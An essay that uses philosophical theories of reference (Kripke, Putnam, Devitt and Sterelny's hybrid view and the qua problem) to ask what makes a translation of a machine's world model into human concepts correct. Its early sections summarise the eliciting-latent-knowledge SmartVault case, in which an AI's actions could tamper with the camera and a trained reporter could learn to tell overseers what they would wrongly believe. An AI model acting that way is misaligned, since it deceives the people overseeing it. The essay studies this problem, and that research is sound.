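# Causal-descriptive hybrid theories of reference as a standard for locating human concepts in a machine's world model

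## Why translating a machine's beliefs needs a theory of reference

A theory of reference explains what makes a word stand for a particular thing, its referent. "Aristotle" stands for one Greek philosopher and "gold" for one metal because of something about speakers, their history or their surroundings. Until the 1970s, most philosophers thought that the descriptions speakers have in mind determine what a word refers to. Critics then argued that reference depends mostly on causal links between speakers and things. Causal-descriptive hybrid theories combine the two. In the version that the philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny adopted, a word gets its referent partly from a causal link to samples and partly from a description of what sort of thing the samples are.

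Philosophers developed these theories to explain how human words refer to things. The same question has since come up in AI safety, where a person asks something in ordinary words and the answer has to be found in a machine that may represent the world quite differently.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes the SmartVault, an imaginary high-security building that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the building's machinery. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of.

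Many of those action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or interfere with the camera, so that the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal while the real one is gone. Since the predictor correctly predicted this footage, its internal state almost certainly represents the swap or the interference. The obvious way to get that information is to ask the predictor, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

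To get an answer, developers could attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and replies in English. They would train it on scenes so simple that human labellers are sure of the truth, and hope that it stays truthful on scenes that would fool the labellers. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is safe. To explain why, they assume that the human and the predictor each model the world with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault" and "Inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net may have no such variable, only a separate one for what occupies each point in space.

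Training could then produce either of two reporters. The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond, then checks which of the human's options that location falls under. If the diamond is in a robber's pack, it answers "no", whatever the footage shows. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, and predicts what a person who saw them would conclude. If the footage would fool that person, it answers "yes".

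The direct translator and the human simulator always agree on the training scenes, so their scores cannot distinguish them. If the labellers sometimes err, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the errors. Preferring simpler reporters may not favour the direct translator either. The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, but its size stays the same however large the predictor grows. The direct translator may need longer and longer functions as the predictor's net gets bigger and moves further from human concepts, eventually becoming the more complex of the two. Researchers still frame the problem with this pair of reporters, as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator.

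### Three ways for ontologies to differ

An ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables that a person or machine uses to represent the world. In an ontology mismatch, the person's ontology and the machine's differ so much that there is no obvious one-to-one translation between them. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement note, describes learning to map between the two ontologies as the core difficulty.

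Christiano and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mismatch. In the first, the machine works at a lower physical level than people do. For example, people think of rigid bodies and fluids while the machine represents atoms and the void, or people use the standard model of physics while the machine represents vibrating strings. In the second, the machine uses higher-level abstractions that people lack. For instance, it might use unfamiliar principles about memes to forecast a society's long-run course, without representing what any individual believes or wants. The third kind is messy, because the machine's variables are neither above nor below the human ones, and a person might not recognise them as abstractions. The model might mix rules for reasoning with beliefs about particular things, or rely on tangled correlations with no hierarchy.

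The paper's main concern is the messy kind of mismatch. It describes the deep physical kind as a useful mental picture and a good source of simple examples, but not as very likely. Even if it occurred, it would probably be one of the easier cases, since scientists are good at tracking how a new physical theory accounts for the objects of the old one. This is a reason for some caution about what follows. Nearly all the standard examples in the philosophy of reference, such as water and H2O, resemble the deep physical kind, so a theory that handles them well has so far been tested mainly on what are probably the easier cases.

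### What would make a translation correct

The direct translator needs a function for every human variable, and something has to make one function right and another wrong. In a note to their report, Christiano and colleagues concede that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do", or even to say why anyone should expect such functions to exist. Their intuition is that both nets presumably correspond to reality somehow, since both make good predictions, and that the right translation would compose the two correspondences, going from the predictor's net to reality and then from reality to the human's net. They think a better philosophical understanding of how a net corresponds to reality is one possible approach to the whole problem, though perhaps not a necessary one.

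"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has a decent reason for proceeding without a theory of reference. Its method is to look for clear failures of proposed training schemes, and when a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, "yes, it is still there" is wrong on anybody's account. That is enough for finding failures, but it is less satisfying as a description of success. The paper's first sign that a model knows an answer is that the question concerns something in the real world, which it labels Z and calls the "referent". Later signs concern whether some feature of the model's computation tracks Z, so the human's word must already have a referent before anyone can apply the test. The paper also aims to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence in any given net, rather than relying on the hope that they would simply recognise it on seeing it.

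A theory of reference bears on the second leg of the composed route, which links reality to the human's concepts. If the theory settles what "diamond" stands for, the remaining task is to find whatever in the predictor's world model tracks that thing. This would supply only a standard of correctness. Training could still produce the human simulator, even if we knew exactly why its answers were wrong.

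A related debate is about the machine's own words. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that work in the tradition of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam undermines the argument that a language model's words cannot refer because the model receives only strings of symbols. They do not claim to show that the words do refer. In the vault example, the words belong to the person asking the question, and hardly anyone doubts that they refer. The difficulty is to say what they refer to in terms that someone reading the machine's variables could use.

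### Descriptions, ignorance and error

Any theory of reference has to answer the question Devitt asks in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity* (2021): in virtue of what does a name refer to its object? Descriptivists answer that a word refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell tied each name to a single description, while later descriptivists preferred a cluster. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke breaks the cluster view into theses to attack them one at a time. On the cluster view, if a single object satisfies most of a speaker's beliefs about X, perhaps with some beliefs counting for more than others, that object is the referent of "X". If no single object does, "X" has no referent. Descriptivists treat words for kinds in the same way, usually with descriptions of features that anyone can observe.

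This would be convenient for translating a machine's world model, because we could list what people believe about diamonds and look for the variable that makes most of those beliefs true.

Kripke's main objection to descriptivism is that people can use a name to refer to someone even when their beliefs about him are false or too vague to single him out. The only thing many people have heard about Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered the axioms for the natural numbers that bear his name. According to Kripke, Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If descriptivism were right, these people would be referring to Dedekind whenever they said "Peano", and their sentence "Peano discovered the axioms" would be true. But they are plainly talking about Peano and have a false belief about him. Similarly, someone who can say of Richard Feynman only that he is "a physicist or something" has no description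 that fits only Feynman, but still uses the name to refer to him.

Devitt thinks this is about as close to a decisive argument as philosophy gets. He stresses that the cases are ordinary ones. They involve no science fiction, and anyone can produce more of them. He does not claim that the argument applies to every word. Perhaps all competent speakers of English do associate "bachelor" with "adult unmarried male", in which case a description theory of that word may survive.

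Suppose the vault's guard knows the diamond only from the monitor, as the glittering stone on the pedestal. After the swap, the fake fits nearly everything the guard believes about the diamond. If a descriptivist lets those beliefs decide what the guard's word "diamond" refers to, it refers to the fake, and the human simulator's answer, "yes, the diamond is there", comes out true. The descriptivist can add beliefs about where the stone came from or what it is made of, but the guard may not have any that are both true and specific enough to pick out the original.

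### Grounding and borrowing

In Kripke's alternative, a name starts with a grounding, which he calls a baptism, when someone names a thing by pointing to it or describing it. Other people then borrow the name. They hear it in conversation, pass it on, and use it to refer to the same thing, even if they have never met it and couldn't pick it out. The person who knows almost nothing about Feynman can still refer to him because a chain of conversations links their use of the name to Feynman himself. For Kripke, the actual chain matters, even if the speaker doesn't remember it.

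To borrow a name's reference, a speaker need only intend, when learning the name, to use it with the same reference as the person who supplied it. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. Kripke does not require the borrower to intend to defer to the source with every later use, though Devitt points out that many readers have taken him to. The borrower may even forget who the source was.

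Kripke said little about how pointing picks out an object. Devitt proposes that a grounding is a causal link between a person and an object on which that person's perception is focused. Raatikainen explains in *Natural Kind Terms Again* that Devitt later added the idea of multiple grounding, in which further perceptual encounters also tie the word to its bearer. These encounters can make the word's reference more definite over time, or shift it.

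Kripke offered this as a better picture and declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for reference. Some causal chains plainly do not preserve reference. For example, a causal chain links the name "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him.

Descriptivists can reply with causal descriptivism, which takes whatever relation R the causal theorist says connects a name to its bearer and puts it into a description. Speakers then associate the name with "the thing that stands in R to my present use of this name", which gives the right referents for "Peano" and "Feynman". Devitt objects that every competent speaker would need to know that R connects the name to its bearer, although not even causal theorists can be confident that they have found R. He also objects that if the name does stand in R to its bearer, that alone explains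 why it refers, so the description adds nothing to the explanation. The second objection also applies to machines, because anyone who could trace R from a human word to its referent would not need to consult what speakers believe about R.

### Sharing the sample's nature

Unlike a name for one object, a word for a kind must apply beyond a few samples to things that nobody has yet encountered. Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) explains how. Suppose someone points at a glass and says "this liquid is water". The word then applies to anything that is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, meaning any liquid that shares its important physical properties. Finding out whether a sample shares them is a matter for science and may take indefinitely long. The definition also presupposes that the glass holds the liquid that speakers have generally been calling "water", so the speaker would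 withdraw it if the glass turned out to hold gin.

Putnam's best-known illustration is Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid people drink and find in lakes is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, no one on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth had the same thoughts and feelings, but the first speaker's word "water" applied to H2O and the duplicate's to XYZ, because those were the liquids around them. So what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the word applies to.

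Another of his cases is closer to the vault example. Archimedes would have called a piece of metal gold if it passed every test he had, even if modern laboratory tests could distinguish it from gold. Putnam thinks he would have been wrong, because his word already applied only to things with the same hidden structure as ordinary gold. People today can judge that he was wrong, Putnam says, by using the best theory available. An AI system with a better theory than its users stands to them roughly as a modern chemist stands to Archimedes. The human simulator would tell Archimedes that the metal is gold, while the direct translator would tell him that it isn't.

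This relies on realism, the assumption that the later theory describes the same things as the earlier one and describes them better. A strict antirealist sees no reason to judge Archimedes' word by modern chemistry. Putnam replies that such a person should stop asking what the word was true of, rather than redefine that as whatever passed Archimedes' tests. He adds that experiments could have persuaded Archimedes. If Archimedes had seen the odd piece melt or conduct differently from the rest, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold. This is less reassuring when the mismatch between the machine's ontology and ours is messy, because there may be no experiment or explanation that a human could follow from the machine's variables back to the familiar word.

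The words "important" and "liquid" in Putnam's formula also need explaining. Putnam grants that importance depends on interests, so "water" may mean the chemically pure substance in one conversation and the stuff in Lake Michigan in another. "Liquid" matters because the contents of the glass belong to many kinds, and causal contact with them doesn't settle which kind the speaker has named. "Liquid" helps to narrow the options. It is a sortal, a term that says what sort of thing is being named, and hybrid theories require a sortal for successful grounding.

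This raises two questions for a machine whose world model is finer-grained than the human one. First, do a causal link and a sortal together pick out one variable? Where a person has the single word "water", the machine may have separate variables for the pure compound, the mixture in lakes and many things in between, all of them liquid and present in the samples. Second, what happens when the sortal is false? Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame the flu on miasma while their AI system represents viruses, and would like the system to say that miasma was present at a party where ten guests caught the flu, but to deny it if a poisoner had made them ill instead. But if miasma is by definition a kind of bad air, and no bad air was involved, a theory that requires a true sortal seems to imply that the word never had a referent, which would leave the system nothing to translate.

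## The qua problem and Devitt and Sterelny's answer to it

The difficulty with Putnam's glass of water is known as the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". A sample belongs to several kinds, and the problem is to explain what makes a new word apply to it as a member of one kind and not of the others. Devitt struggled with this in *Designation* (1981). Sterelny named the problem in "Natural Kind Terms" (1983), and the two set out a joint answer in their textbook *Language and Reality* (1987, second edition 1999).

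Devitt and Sterelny accepted that people generally name what they seem to name. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, explains that they took the qua problem seriously because people can also name an animal's tail, its colour or the whole family it belongs to. If the same causal contact accompanies all these acts of naming, something besides the contact must determine what is named.

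### Three questions about one act of naming

Suppose someone sees a kitten, points at it and utters a new word. In *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, Papic (2024) separates three questions that Sterelny's paper raises about this scene.

A speaker who introduces a word in front of a kitten could be naming the kitten or one of its properties. "Felix" would name the kitten, while "mammal" would stand for a property that the kitten shares with whales. The light reaching the speaker's eyes could be exactly the same in both cases.

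If the speaker named an object, we still have to say which one. It could be the whole kitten, the kitten minus its hair, or the kitten during the few seconds of the naming, which philosophers call a time-slice. Devitt's favourite example is a cat called Nana, who may only be peering round a corner when she gets her name. Reinikainen mentions the Moon, which people had named as a whole even though, for most of history, they could see only one side of it.

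If the speaker named a property or a kind, we still have to determine which one. Devitt and Sterelny's example is an echidna, which is also a monotreme (one of the few mammals that lay eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. According to the causal theory, the word refers to everything that has the same underlying nature as the sample. "But which underlying nature?" they ask. "The sample shares many." The candidates need not be natural kinds, since a horse may also be a pet, as Jutronić (2019) points out in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*.

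More samples would not settle which kind the word refers to. Someone who points at twenty echidnas shows that the word doesn't refer to the scar on the first one's nose, but all twenty are still monotremes, mammals and vertebrates. The problem also affects kind terms more than names. Reinikainen observes that a name attaches directly to its bearer, while a kind term picks out its kind only through samples, and picks out the samples only through their properties.

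All three questions have counterparts in the vault. A person who points at the stone on the pedestal and says "diamond" is in causal contact with its front surface, the whole stone, its sparkle and its carbon lattice. A detailed enough world model might have a separate variable for each, and the pointing alone would give no reason to choose one over another as what "diamond" refers to.

### A causal link and a sortal

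In *Reference and Causal Chains*, Bianchi (2020) quotes the preface of *Designation*, where Devitt separates his theory of grounding from the theory of borrowing he took from Kripke. The qua problem concerns only grounding.

Sterelny's first answer, in the 1983 paper, used two conditions instead of a sortal. A person who grounds a kind term must have in mind some of the sample's causal powers, such as a cat's power to catch mice, and must be able to tell members of the kind from other things fairly reliably. The philosopher Richard Miller objected that the second condition excludes too little, because a person who can pick out kangaroos is also picking out hopping marsupials, speedy herbivores and tourist attractions. Jutronić makes a similar complaint about causal powers. The sample has the powers of a cat and also those of an animal, so we still need to know which ones count.

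*Language and Reality* answers the qua problem by adding a description. For example, a settler in Australia might see an echidna for the first time and coin a word for it.

The settler perceives the animal, so a causal link runs from this particular echidna to the settler. The settler also thinks, consciously or unconsciously, of whatever is causing the experience under a general "categorial" term, or sortal, such as "animal" or "material object". Devitt and Sterelny do not require the settler to be able to put the sortal into words.

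The sortal then determines which of the things the causal link reaches is the word's referent. If the settler is naming a pet and thinks of it as an animal, the word refers to the whole creature, not to its spines or a few seconds of its life. If the settler is naming a kind and thinks of it as an animal species, the word refers to echidnas, not to monotremes or mammals in general. If the causal link reaches nothing of the sort the settler has in mind, the grounding fails and the word has no referent.

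Devitt and Sterelny think it doesn't help to say that the settler intended to name the whole animal, because we would then have to ask what made the intention about the whole animal. The sortal is supposed to answer that question. Most of the later criticism is about whether it does, or only raises the same question about the sortal.

### Names, natural kinds and pencils

*Language and Reality* treats names and natural kind terms in much the same way. According to Jutronić, the view is that grounding either sort of term requires both a causal link and a description, while borrowing it requires only a causal link. People long associated "whale" with "fish" but were still talking about whales, so a borrower can refer successfully even while associating a false sortal with the term.

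A sortal must specify more for a kind term than for a name. For the name of a pet echidna, "animal" is nearly enough, because once it rules out the echidna's parts and time-slices, only one animal is in view. For the word "echidna", it is far from enough. Echidnas, monotremes, mammals and vertebrates are all kinds of animal, so the sortal must also indicate a level of classification, as "species" does. Devitt and Sterelny's own example, "animal", therefore suits names much better than kind terms.

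Devitt and Sterelny hold that experts fix the reference of artefact words such as "pencil" by description, with no sample required, so it is doubtful that the qua problem arises for them. They also think that borrowers of such a word need a partly correct description, so a person who was completely mistaken about pencils could not use "pencil" to refer to them. Devitt was more hesitant about this in 2021. He thought a person could acquire "sloop" without knowing that a sloop has one mast with a mainsail and a jib, but perhaps not without associating it with "boat". He said that our intuitions about whether people can borrow "boat" itself are weak and that evidence from actual usage is needed.

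### Why the description can say so little

According to Reinikainen, any hybrid theory requires the description to be informative and true of the thing named.

A description is informative if it rules something out. "Let that thing be called a tiger" rules out nothing, since the tiger's stripes, shape and species all count as things. "Let that material or physical thing be called a tiger" is a borderline case, because it is hard to say which non-physical candidates it should exclude, and it doesn't exclude the stripes. The description "animal species" excludes the stripes, the individual tiger and the cat family.

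The demand for truth has a different origin, which is that some words appear to have no referent even though people introduced them in response to something real. Chemists who spoke of "phlogiston", a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, were looking at actual fires, and people who spoke of witches were talking about actual neighbours. On the hybrid view, neither word refers, because the descriptions that went with them were false of whatever was there. If causal contact were enough, both ought to refer to something. The same rule implies that if cats turned out to be demons, a grounding of "cat" under "animal species" would have failed and there would be no cats, a conclusion Kripke and Putnam both thought was wrong.

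The sortal must also be true of the sample because it has to select one of the sample's many kinds, and a description that fits none of them selects nothing. A defender of hybrid theories could try to relax this requirement, for example by settling for the nearest kind, but would then have to explain what makes one kind nearer than another.

Neither condition requires the description to identify the referent. Papic points out that many things can satisfy the description, because causal contact also helps to fix the referent. There are more than a million animal species, but the settler is looking at a member of only one. The settler may not know that echidnas lay eggs or are related to the platypus, and may firmly believe that they are a sort of hedgehog, but the word can still refer to echidnas.

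This lets Devitt and Sterelny adopt a description without giving up Kripke's argument from ignorance and error. They stress that the concession is small, because the categorial term does not identify anything by itself and only the people who ground a word need to have it. But Papic is right that some of the old difficulty returns. People can introduce a word while being deeply wrong about what they are naming, and sometimes they will be wrong about the sortal.

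### When some groundings go wrong

If a name's reference depended only on a single naming ceremony, one mistaken thought at that moment could permanently leave the name without a referent. Multiple grounding makes this much less likely, because later encounters with the bearer also tie the name to it. In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt (2025) says that a network of causal chains comes to support a name, and that the original ceremony is only one part of it.

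Kripke's example of two people who see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones shows how this helps. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. Devitt argues that two causal processes are involved. One leads from Smith, through what the speakers see, to the thought they are expressing, so in one sense they are talking about Smith. The other leads from Jones to their established ability to use the name "Jones". The name still refers to Jones because that ability rests on many encounters with him, and one mistaken sighting barely changes the pattern.

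If people applied a name to the wrong thing on enough sightings, the name's reference would change. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island after European travellers misunderstood the name. Devitt explains such changes as changes in the pattern of groundings. During the change, a name may have substantial groundings in two things, and its reference is then confused.

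The same reasoning should extend to sortals, so one false sortal need not permanently prevent a word from referring. Suppose some sailors coined a word for whales while thinking of them as a kind of fish. On the hybrid view, their grounding failed. But if other people later used the word in front of whales while thinking of them as a kind of animal, those groundings could succeed, and the word could acquire a referent it lacked at the start.

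Multiple grounding can correct errors about which samples belong together, but it doesn't help when everyone who grounds the word makes the same mistake, as presumably happened with "witch". It also doesn't solve the qua problem, because every echidna in a later grounding is also a monotreme, and something must still determine which kind is being named.

### What grounds the sortal?

The most obvious objection to the hybrid theory is that a sortal is itself made of words or concepts, and these need referents as well. Reinikainen develops this into a regress, which we can set out in steps:

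1. A grounding succeeds only if the person performing it associates the new word with a true and informative description. For "cat", suppose the description is "animal species".
2. "Animal species" can exclude other candidates only if it already refers to something.
3. It must have acquired its referent without the help of "cat", or of any other word whose grounding relied on "animal species". Otherwise the explanation goes in a circle.
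4. If people grounded it in samples, they needed a further description to settle what the samples were samples of. If they defined it in other words, the same question arises about those words.
5. An uninformative description such as "thing" cannot end the series, because it excludes nothing.

So either the series never ends, or at least one word acquired its referent without any true and informative description. Borrowing does not solve this problem, because a chain of borrowers has to lead back to somebody who grounded the word.

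Each step seems right, but the argument establishes only that the hybrid theory can't be true of every word. Devitt and Sterelny could accept that and say that the theory is true of words like "echidna", provided people can ground some more basic set of words in another way. They suggested that very general sortals, or simple demonstratives like "this", might connect to the world directly and supply the material for everything else. The philosophers Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, in a passage from 2000 that Jutronić quotes, found the suggestion interesting but knew of nobody who had successfully developed it.

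Child development also provides some evidence against the hybrid theory, which might lead us to expect children to learn general categories first and use them to ground specific ones. Reinikainen cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's finding that children learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle". The fact that adults say "car" more often than "vehicle" doesn't fully explain this order. Children also find it more natural to classify an unfamiliar object under a basic kind like *dog* than under a broader one. Reinikainen conjectures that the first human speakers may likewise have referred to kinds around them before they could describe those kinds in more general terms, but he admits that this is less secure because nobody knows how language began.

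This evidence is suggestive, but a hybrid theorist has two fair replies. The first is that children mostly borrow the word "dog" from adults, and borrowing doesn't require a sortal. The second is that the evidence concerns only which words children learn first. A child who has no word for animals may still sort animals from furniture, and Devitt and Sterelny allow the sortal to be unconscious. But this second reply moves the regress from the word "animal" to the concept. Devitt and Sterelny themselves hold that a word gets its reference from the mental representation it expresses, so the hybrid theorist still has to explain why the child's representation is about animals.

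### The sceptical objection

Martin Kusch, in a 2006 book on Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, argued that relying on what the namer thinks exposes the causal theory to a much more general attack. Kripke himself developed this attack in a 1982 book, as an argument that words have no meaning at all.

Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, summarises it. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which we can write as ⊕:

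x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If you meant quus, your answer should have been 5. All your previous sums fit quus as well as they fit plus, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. Kripke considered several answers, including the rules you have followed and your dispositions to respond, and concluded that none works. If he is right, there is no fact about what anybody means by any word.

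Kripke did not consider the causal theory of reference, which seems a promising place to look for a fact that settles what a speaker means. Colin McGinn remarked that there are no aardvarks in the causal chain behind his use of "tigers", so he can't have meant aardvarks. Kusch replies with the qua problem. The sceptic can ask whether the name "Kripke" has always referred to Kripnam, a being who is Kripke until 2006 and Putnam from then on. McGinn can answer that Putnam was not at the christening. But according to the hybrid theory, the name's reference also depends on what the person who gave it was thinking, for example that they were naming an individual. The sceptic can suggest that by "individual" they meant "quindividual", a word that applies to things spread across the lives of two people. The causal theorist therefore needs a sortal such as "individual" to answer the qua problem, but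 the sceptic can reinterpret that sortal.

Douglas tries to protect the sortal by appealing to assertability conditions, the circumstances in which other speakers will accept what someone says. These conditions exist whatever we think of Kripke's argument, and they restrict how people use words. They also depend on the words' causal history. If Sam's parents had named him Bob, people would now accept "Bob" and not "Sam". The words that run through a namer's mind have causal histories too, so other speakers' reactions also constrain how the namer uses them. For example, nobody would accept a use of "individual" that switched from Kripke to Putnam in 2006.

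This reply is not very convincing. Jutronić objects that it concerns how a community goes on using a word it already has, while the qua problem is about how the word first got its referent. The reply also faces a difficulty within the sceptical argument, because everything that speakers said about individuals up to 2005 fits "quindividual" just as well. If Douglas appeals to how they would have reacted afterwards, he is relying on dispositions, which Kripke had already examined and rejected. Douglas concedes that assertability conditions do not entail that "individual" means any particular thing. Such conditions might explain why conversation runs smoothly, but a theory of reference has to say what the word stands for.

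Still, if Kusch's argument works, it applies equally to descriptivism and to the claim that anyone has ever meant *plus*, so it is not a special reason to reject the hybrid theory. It is a more specific problem for Devitt because he wanted to explain reference naturalistically, in terms that do not already assume that thoughts are about things. The sortal is itself a thought about something, and nothing so far has explained how it comes to be about that thing.

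### A foundation in perception

Devitt and Sterelny recognised this gap and, in *Language and Reality*, suggested filling it with a theory of perception. On this proposal, perceiving a rabbit means being in a state whose biological function is to represent rabbits. A grounding of "rabbit" concerns rabbits, not mammals or vertebrates, because it involves a perceptual state with that function. The function comes from natural selection, not from a description, so it could end the regress.

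Sterelny had worked out parts of this in a 1990 book, using colour as an example. The qua problem arises even for a person's first concept of red, which might be about a colour, one shade of it or a certain intensity of light. But the visual system compensates for changes in lighting, and its biological function is to track the colours of surfaces, which are stable and useful to know. That is a reason to think the concept is about the colour rather than the intensity of the light. Concepts such as *tiger* would then build on this base, combining contact with tigers and a rough perceptual picture of what they look like.

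Jutronić considers this the most promising route, and thinks that Karen Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) makes it more plausible. On Neander's basic formula, a perceptual state R represents C if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to C because of the features that make something C. On the simple version of her theory, a frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, not a fly as such or frog food. She can also explain why perception represents an object and not the light that the object reflects. The system evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

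The frog example also shows that this theory is far from solving the qua problem for kind terms. If the frog's perception represents only something small, dark and moving, a settler's perception of an echidna may represent only something small, spiny and moving, which leaves undecided whether "echidna" refers to the species, to monotremes or to mammals. Natural selection may have equipped people to recognise whole moving objects, but it can hardly have equipped English settlers to recognise echidnas, which none of their ancestors had met. So a biological function might explain why a name attaches to a whole animal, but for most kind terms we would also need a way to get from simple perceptual content to concepts. Neander calls this the ramping-up problem, and restricts her theory to perception that does not involve concepts. She does hint at how it might be solved, suggesting for example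 that the mind might average the shapes of many cows or many carrots, which could be why children learn such categories easily.

A theory of learning might go further. Jutronić describes a model of the cerebral cortex by the philosopher Dan Ryder (2004), in which each brain cell adjusts its connections until its inputs agree. If they agree because of a real regularity, the cell becomes tuned to the source of that regularity. Horses neigh, have manes and hooves and share a shape, while animals in general share more abstract features, such as being able to move by themselves. According to Ryder, there is normally a fact about which cluster of features guided the cell's adjustment, and this determines whether the cell represents horses or animals. Unlike an inherited function, Ryder's account could apply to kinds that are new to the learner. It gives the right sort of answer to the which-kind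 question, but only if the brain learns this way and one cluster did most of the guiding. Someone who has met horses but hardly any other animals may have learned from both clusters at once.

### Whether names need a sortal at all

The philosopher Marga Reimer, in an exchange with Devitt that Jutronić mentions, denies that proper names require this account. Reimer argues that people name whole objects by default, for psychological reasons, so a causal theorist can explain why "Nana" refers to the whole cat without attributing a description to the namer. Reimer also rejects the claim that a radical mistake makes the naming fail, and uses a series of thought experiments to suggest that a name can attach to a thing even when the namer is badly wrong about what it is. For natural kind terms, Reimer accepts that the qua problem may be genuine but does not endorse Devitt and Sterelny's solution.

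The appeal to a default is persuasive for ordinary names. Hardly anyone wants to name a time-slice, so it would be strange if every parent had to exclude time-slices in thought before naming a baby. It is less clear that the default makes descriptions unnecessary altogether. People do sometimes name parts of things, such as one face of a mountain, and something about how they are thinking, plausibly a sortal, must then override the default.

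Devitt has moved some way in this direction. In 2015 he wrote that he had "struggled mightily" with the qua problem but now wondered whether that had been a mistake, since it might be a problem more for psychology than for philosophy. Reinikainen reports him as saying that the problem is not really philosophical, which is a little stronger than what Devitt wrote. The remark is also narrower than it sounds, because it occurs in a paper about names, where the question was why a person's perception focuses on a whole object and not some part of it. Psychologists who study attention may well be able to answer that, but it is much less obvious that they could say why "echidna" applies to one level of classification and not to another.

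A theory of reference still needs an answer to the qua problem, even if psychologists supply it. Penelope Maddy made a similar point in 1984, when she proposed that the structure of the namer's brain determines whether a word refers to a triangle or to its corners. She argued that explaining how reference could be determinate is enough to show that it is, and that the explanation can be scientific instead of conceptual.

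In his most recent work, Devitt moves further away from requiring sortals for names. He says in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* that a causal link through perception *fully* fixes the reference of ordinary names and of simple demonstratives like "this". In *Language and Reality*, names needed a categorial term as well. For phrases such as "that animal", he says the causal link only *largely* fixes reference, because the word "animal" helps to determine the referent, and he calls such reference hybrid. The paper is about words for single objects and does not revise the account of kind terms. If anything, it leaves room for a hybrid account of them, because a person who introduces "echidna" by saying "that animal species" uses the kind of phrase for which Devitt keeps a description.

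Devitt's collected papers, *Reference and Beyond* (2025), include new postscripts, which would have been an obvious place to retract his older view. In *Interview with Michael Devitt on philosophy of language, Saul Kripke, and naturalism*, Reinikainen asked whether the postscripts contained any key changes. Devitt talked about a theory of what speakers mean, a theory of pointing gestures, the similarities between his early work and that of Evans, and criticisms of his views on how kind terms apply across possible worlds. He did not mention the qua problem. He was not trying to list everything in the postscripts, so this is only weak evidence that he still thinks names may do without a sortal and still accepts the answer he gave with Sterelny for kind terms.

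## How much the description has to say

A sortal such as "animal species" is enough description for the word "echidna" because people can see the animal and already sort animals into species. A sortal does less for "gold", because "metal" is true of a nugget but doesn't specify what another lump must share with it to be the same metal. Electrons are harder still, since nobody who named them could see one. Several philosophers have therefore kept Devitt and Sterelny's combination of a causal link and a description, but replaced the sortal with a description of a causal role. On these theories, a word refers to whatever produces certain effects, provided the description of how it produces them is true.

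### Samples, foils and a hidden cause

Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed a theory of this type for natural kind terms in 2000. In their theory, the people who introduce a term have samples of the kind and foils, which are things they want to exclude. They list properties that every sample has, choosing the list so that each foil lacks at least one. Then they conjecture that some "inner structure" of the samples (as quoted by Reinikainen) helps to cause every property on the list.

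Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, gives the full definition. In outline, the term refers to everything that has an inner constitution K, where K meets two conditions:

1. For every sample and every listed property, K is part of the total cause of that property in that sample.
2. None of the foils has K.

The total cause of a property is everything that together suffices to produce it. Brigandt explains in *Biological Kinds and the Causal Theory of Reference* why K can be only part of the total cause. If K were the total cause of gold's yellowness, anything with K would have to be yellow, and nobody could discover gold of another colour. Stanford and Kitcher wanted to allow for such discoveries. According to Weber, in *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds*, their own example was "acid", a term that applies to some substances without the properties people first used to identify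 acids.

Suppose people introduce "gold" with a nugget, a ring and a coin, and list its properties as yellow, shiny and easy to hammer into sheets. Their foils are copper, which is the wrong colour, and fool's gold, which shatters under the hammer. The total cause of the nugget's colour includes a trace of silver, but the coin contains none, so silver cannot be K. Daylight contributes to the colour of all three samples but not to their softness under the hammer, so it cannot be K either. The metallic bonding between the atoms contributes to every property in every sample and would qualify if there were no foils, but copper has metallic bonding too. Atomic number 79, the number of protons in each nucleus, contributes to every property in every sample, and neither foil has it.

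The people who introduced the word had to be right about the properties and that some common cause explained them, but they did not need to know about protons. If there is no such cause, the word has no referent.

The choice of properties matters as much as the choice of samples. Gold has only one stable isotope, so almost every atom in the nugget, the ring and the coin also has 118 neutrons. If the list had mentioned only weight, there would have been as much reason to include the neutrons in K as the protons. But the neutrons have almost no effect on colour, so with colour on the list the word applies to the element and not just to that isotope.

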